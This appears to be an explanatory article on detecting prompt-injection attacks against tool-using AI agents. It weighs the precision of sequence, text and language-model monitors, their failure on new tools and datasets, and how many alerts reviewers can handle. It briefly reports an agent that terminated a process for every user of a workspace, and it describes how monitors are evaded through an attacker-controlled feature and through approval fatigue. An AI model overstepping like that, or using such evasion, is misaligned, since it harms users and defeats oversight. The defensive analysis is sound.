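| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, open model | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, commercial model | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

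Despite a respectable AUROC of 0.879, the combined model raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision falls to 0.4% when the attack share is 0.1%. The sequence model does much better, which is some evidence that the order of tools helps, though the model's greater flexibility could also explain the improvement. The text model's perfect precision is misleading.

Precision also depends on which harmless runs the test includes. AgentDrift has ordinary harmless runs and "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks, like the shop's catalogue export. The combined model flagged 11.8% of the ordinary runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack share, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A shop whose manager exports the customer list every week should therefore expect lower precision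 than one that only answers questions about orders.

### When the agent gets new tools

Intrusion detectors also encounter activity that was absent from their training data. Sommer and Paxson made this point about network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). The title refers to the assumption in most machine learning that the training examples cover the possibilities. Abbasi and colleagues cite the paper and test one measurable version of the problem, the share of tool calls that use a tool known from training.

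To vary the share of calls to known tools, the researchers hid some tool names at test time and changed nothing else. When every tool was known, the sequence model ranked runs best, followed by the combined model and then the behaviour model, which doesn't use tool names. The order began to reverse somewhere between 78% and 48% known calls. With no known tools, the behaviour model had an AUROC of 0.830, while the combined model had fallen to 0.787 and the sequence model to 0.674. False alarms rose even more sharply, with the sequence model flagging 4.5% of harmless runs when every tool was known and 73.7% when none were.

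Much of this happens because the sequence model represents every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" token, which never appears in training. Here the token's untrained value happened to push the model towards classifying harmless runs as attacks. Abbasi and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the unknown token during training. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% whatever the share of known tools, and accuracy on familiar tools did not fall. With no known tools, the AUROC was 0.794, better than before but still below that of the behaviour model.

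Thresholds can fail on new kinds of work even when the model has no untrained input. The step-embedding model can represent any tool name by its meaning, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless runs on familiar work. When the researchers withheld one kind of work from training, it flagged 4.6–10.6% of harmless runs in medical, coding and web tasks. It caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking and 62.0% in email. Resetting the threshold using 200 unlabelled runs of the new work lowered the alert rate, but the sequence model then missed most attacks.

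New tasks with familiar tools caused little trouble, unlike in Zavrak's comparison of random and task-separated tests. In AgentDrift, all tasks of one kind share the same tools, so a new task still resembles those in the training data. The reversal may also be less common than these figures suggest, since it didn't appear consistently when Abbasi and colleagues withheld one kind of work at a time on AgentDojo.

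A hand-written rule over tool classes fails silently when a new tool has not been labelled, because the rule never matches the tool and the owner sees no flood of false alarms.

### When the data come from somewhere else

In a stricter test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs from five language models, with 2,294 successful attacks and 392 harmless runs. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. Every trained detector scored between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The combined model flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of attacks.

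AgentDojo's attacks aren't unusually hard to recognise. The same kinds of detector, trained on other AgentDojo tasks, had AUROCs ranging from 0.741 for the behaviour model to 0.996 for the text model. The text model had mostly learned how each dataset was made, from clues that wouldn't help the shop. In AgentDrift, for example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs but under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs.

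The behaviour model relied heavily on a surface feature that an attacker controls, and the combined and sequence models also used it. When the researchers changed that feature in AgentDrift's attacks, the combined model's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence model missed every attack. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still work against an agent.

### A monitor trained on neither dataset

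AlignmentCheck did carry over to AgentDojo, where it had an AUROC of 0.930 with the open model and 0.934 with the commercial one. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, describes it as an experimental part of Meta's open-source security framework. In the version tested here, the language model receives the user's request and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so it sees planted text only if the agent copies that text into a call.

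Ranking attacks above harmless runs is easier than choosing the threshold for an alert. With the open model, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of attacks and 17.3% of harmless runs, which gives a precision of 9.6% when 2% of runs are attacks. With the commercial model, it flagged 88.3% of attacks and 3.8% of harmless runs, for a precision of 32%. That estimate has a wide interval (20–59%) because there were few harmless runs. On AgentDrift, the commercial model's precision was only 5.4%. A defender therefore couldn't have predicted the alert load from either benchmark alone.

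Meta had already tested the prompt on AgentDojo, so it may suit that benchmark especially well. Abbasi and colleagues also left out PromptGuard, the framework's separate filter for planted instructions, so their results don't describe the whole product. In Meta's own tests, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of attacks with under 4% false positives. At those rates, precision would be about 29% if 2% of cases were attacks. On AgentDojo, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.1%.

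The monitor seems to work better when tool names indicate what the tools are for. Hiding all the tool names on AgentDrift lowered the open model's AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765. This is a reason to give tools descriptive names, though a misleading name could presumably cause the monitor to make errors.

### What Snowflake found in its own alerts

Results from a company's real traffic are rare. Snowflake, a data platform company, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal use.

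| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

At most 8% of the flagged sessions were true detections, counting every unresolved case as real. Most of the rest were legitimate jobs that resemble attacks, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector uses language models to read whole sessions, so the result does not directly measure how state machines perform. But these jobs would also match many attack sequences, since a permission check and an intruder's reconnaissance can use the same calls.

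Snowflake warns against treating the figures as production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions. The review also didn't count attacks in sessions the detector hadn't flagged, so it gives no detection rate. The confirmed cases include both blocked attempts and actions that had an effect.

Snowflake reports more encouraging results in a separate account of its two-stage system. It says the system processes about 18,000 agent runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. In a trial with about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, the system flagged three people and the company confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. In another trial, with about 6,000 sessions by professional security testers on its staff, the system found risky-looking activity by every participant but raised no alerts after accounting for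 what they were allowed to test.

It is unclear whether the added context caused the difference between the two accounts, because they cover different groups of sessions and possibly different versions of the detector. But the difference is consistent with the shop's experience with the manager's export.

### Combining checks

A detector with poor precision can still help choose which sessions to examine more closely. If 2% of sessions are attacks, the odds that a session is an attack are 20 to 980, and each independent check that flags the session multiplies those odds by its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (T/F).

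Suppose a sequence rule catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless sessions. In 1,000 sessions, 20 of which are attacks, it flags 16 attacks and 196 harmless sessions. If a slower check then reviews the flagged sessions, catching 90% of the attacks and flagging 4% of the harmless ones, about 14 attacks and 8 harmless sessions remain, so precision rises from 7.5% to about 65%. ClawSentry's staged review uses the same principle. The detection rate in this example falls from 80% to 72%, because both checks must flag a session to raise an alert.

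A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both look at the order of tool calls, both will probably flag the manager's export. It is better to follow a sequence rule with a check of the ticket's author and the recipient.

### Blocking, holding or logging

How much precision a defender needs depends on the cost of each mistake. If a missed attack costs L, a wrongly blocked session costs C, and p is the chance that a match is an attack, blocking is cheaper than doing nothing when

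p > C / (C + L)

If a wrongly blocked email costs the shop £20 and a stolen customer list costs £20,000, blocking saves money when at least one match in about 1,000 is real. With one attack in 10,000 sessions and 80% detection, a rule with a 1% false-positive rate meets that threshold because its precision, the share of matches that are real, is 0.8%. At a 20% false-positive rate, precision falls to 0.04%, which is too low to justify blocking. If the attack would instead cause a wrong edit to a record, which costs perhaps £50 to undo, at least 29% of matches would have to be real.

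The formula probably leads to too much blocking, because it leaves out the risk that the owner will switch the rule off after repeated false blocks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for older systems. Acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

When a call is held for approval, a false alarm causes only a delay and a few minutes of work for a reviewer, but reviewers have limited time. If a reviewer at the shop has two hours a day and needs six minutes per case, the shop can hold 20 calls a day. With 1,000 sessions a day and 2% attacks, the sequence model in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues would produce 58 cases a day and the combined model 203. The shop would have to raise the threshold until about 20 remained, and it would then miss more attacks.

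Those 20 cases also have to contain enough real attacks to keep the reviewer alert. If only one session in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags enough sessions to fill the reviewer's two hours has a precision of 4%. On most days the reviewer would see one real attack and about 19 false alarms, and on some days only false alarms.

Approval requests can easily become a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually pay less attention to constant requests. Anthropic uses this argument to support a feature that replaces many prompts with automatic checks, so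 it has an interest in the conclusion. If a shop held every outside email for approval, its reviewer would still be likely to end up approving the theft.

For the shop, the responses might be divided as follows.

| Match | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email contains other customers' records, and no manager asked for it | Block | Ordinary work almost never requires it, and nobody can undo the loss |
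| A manager asks for an export to a recipient who isn't on the supplier list | Hold for approval | It is rare and may be legitimate, and a short delay does little harm |
| The agent retrieves many customer records | Log | No data have left the company, and a later step can still be blocked |
| The session has an unusual order of calls or a high score | Log, or send to a closer check | Many harmless sessions match |

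A defender can estimate these rates before blocking anything. The documentation for Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails*, a related product that scans tool results for planted instructions, recommends running it in a mode that only records detections before switching to blocking. The shop could do the same for a month, review a sample of each rule's matches, and allow a rule to block only if almost none of its matches were legitimate. Reviewing some unflagged sessions would also give a rough idea of what the rules miss, although with one attack in 1,000 sessions, a small sample would probably contain no attacks. When the agent gets a new tool or a new kind of work, the shop should return the affected rules to logging until it has checked them again.
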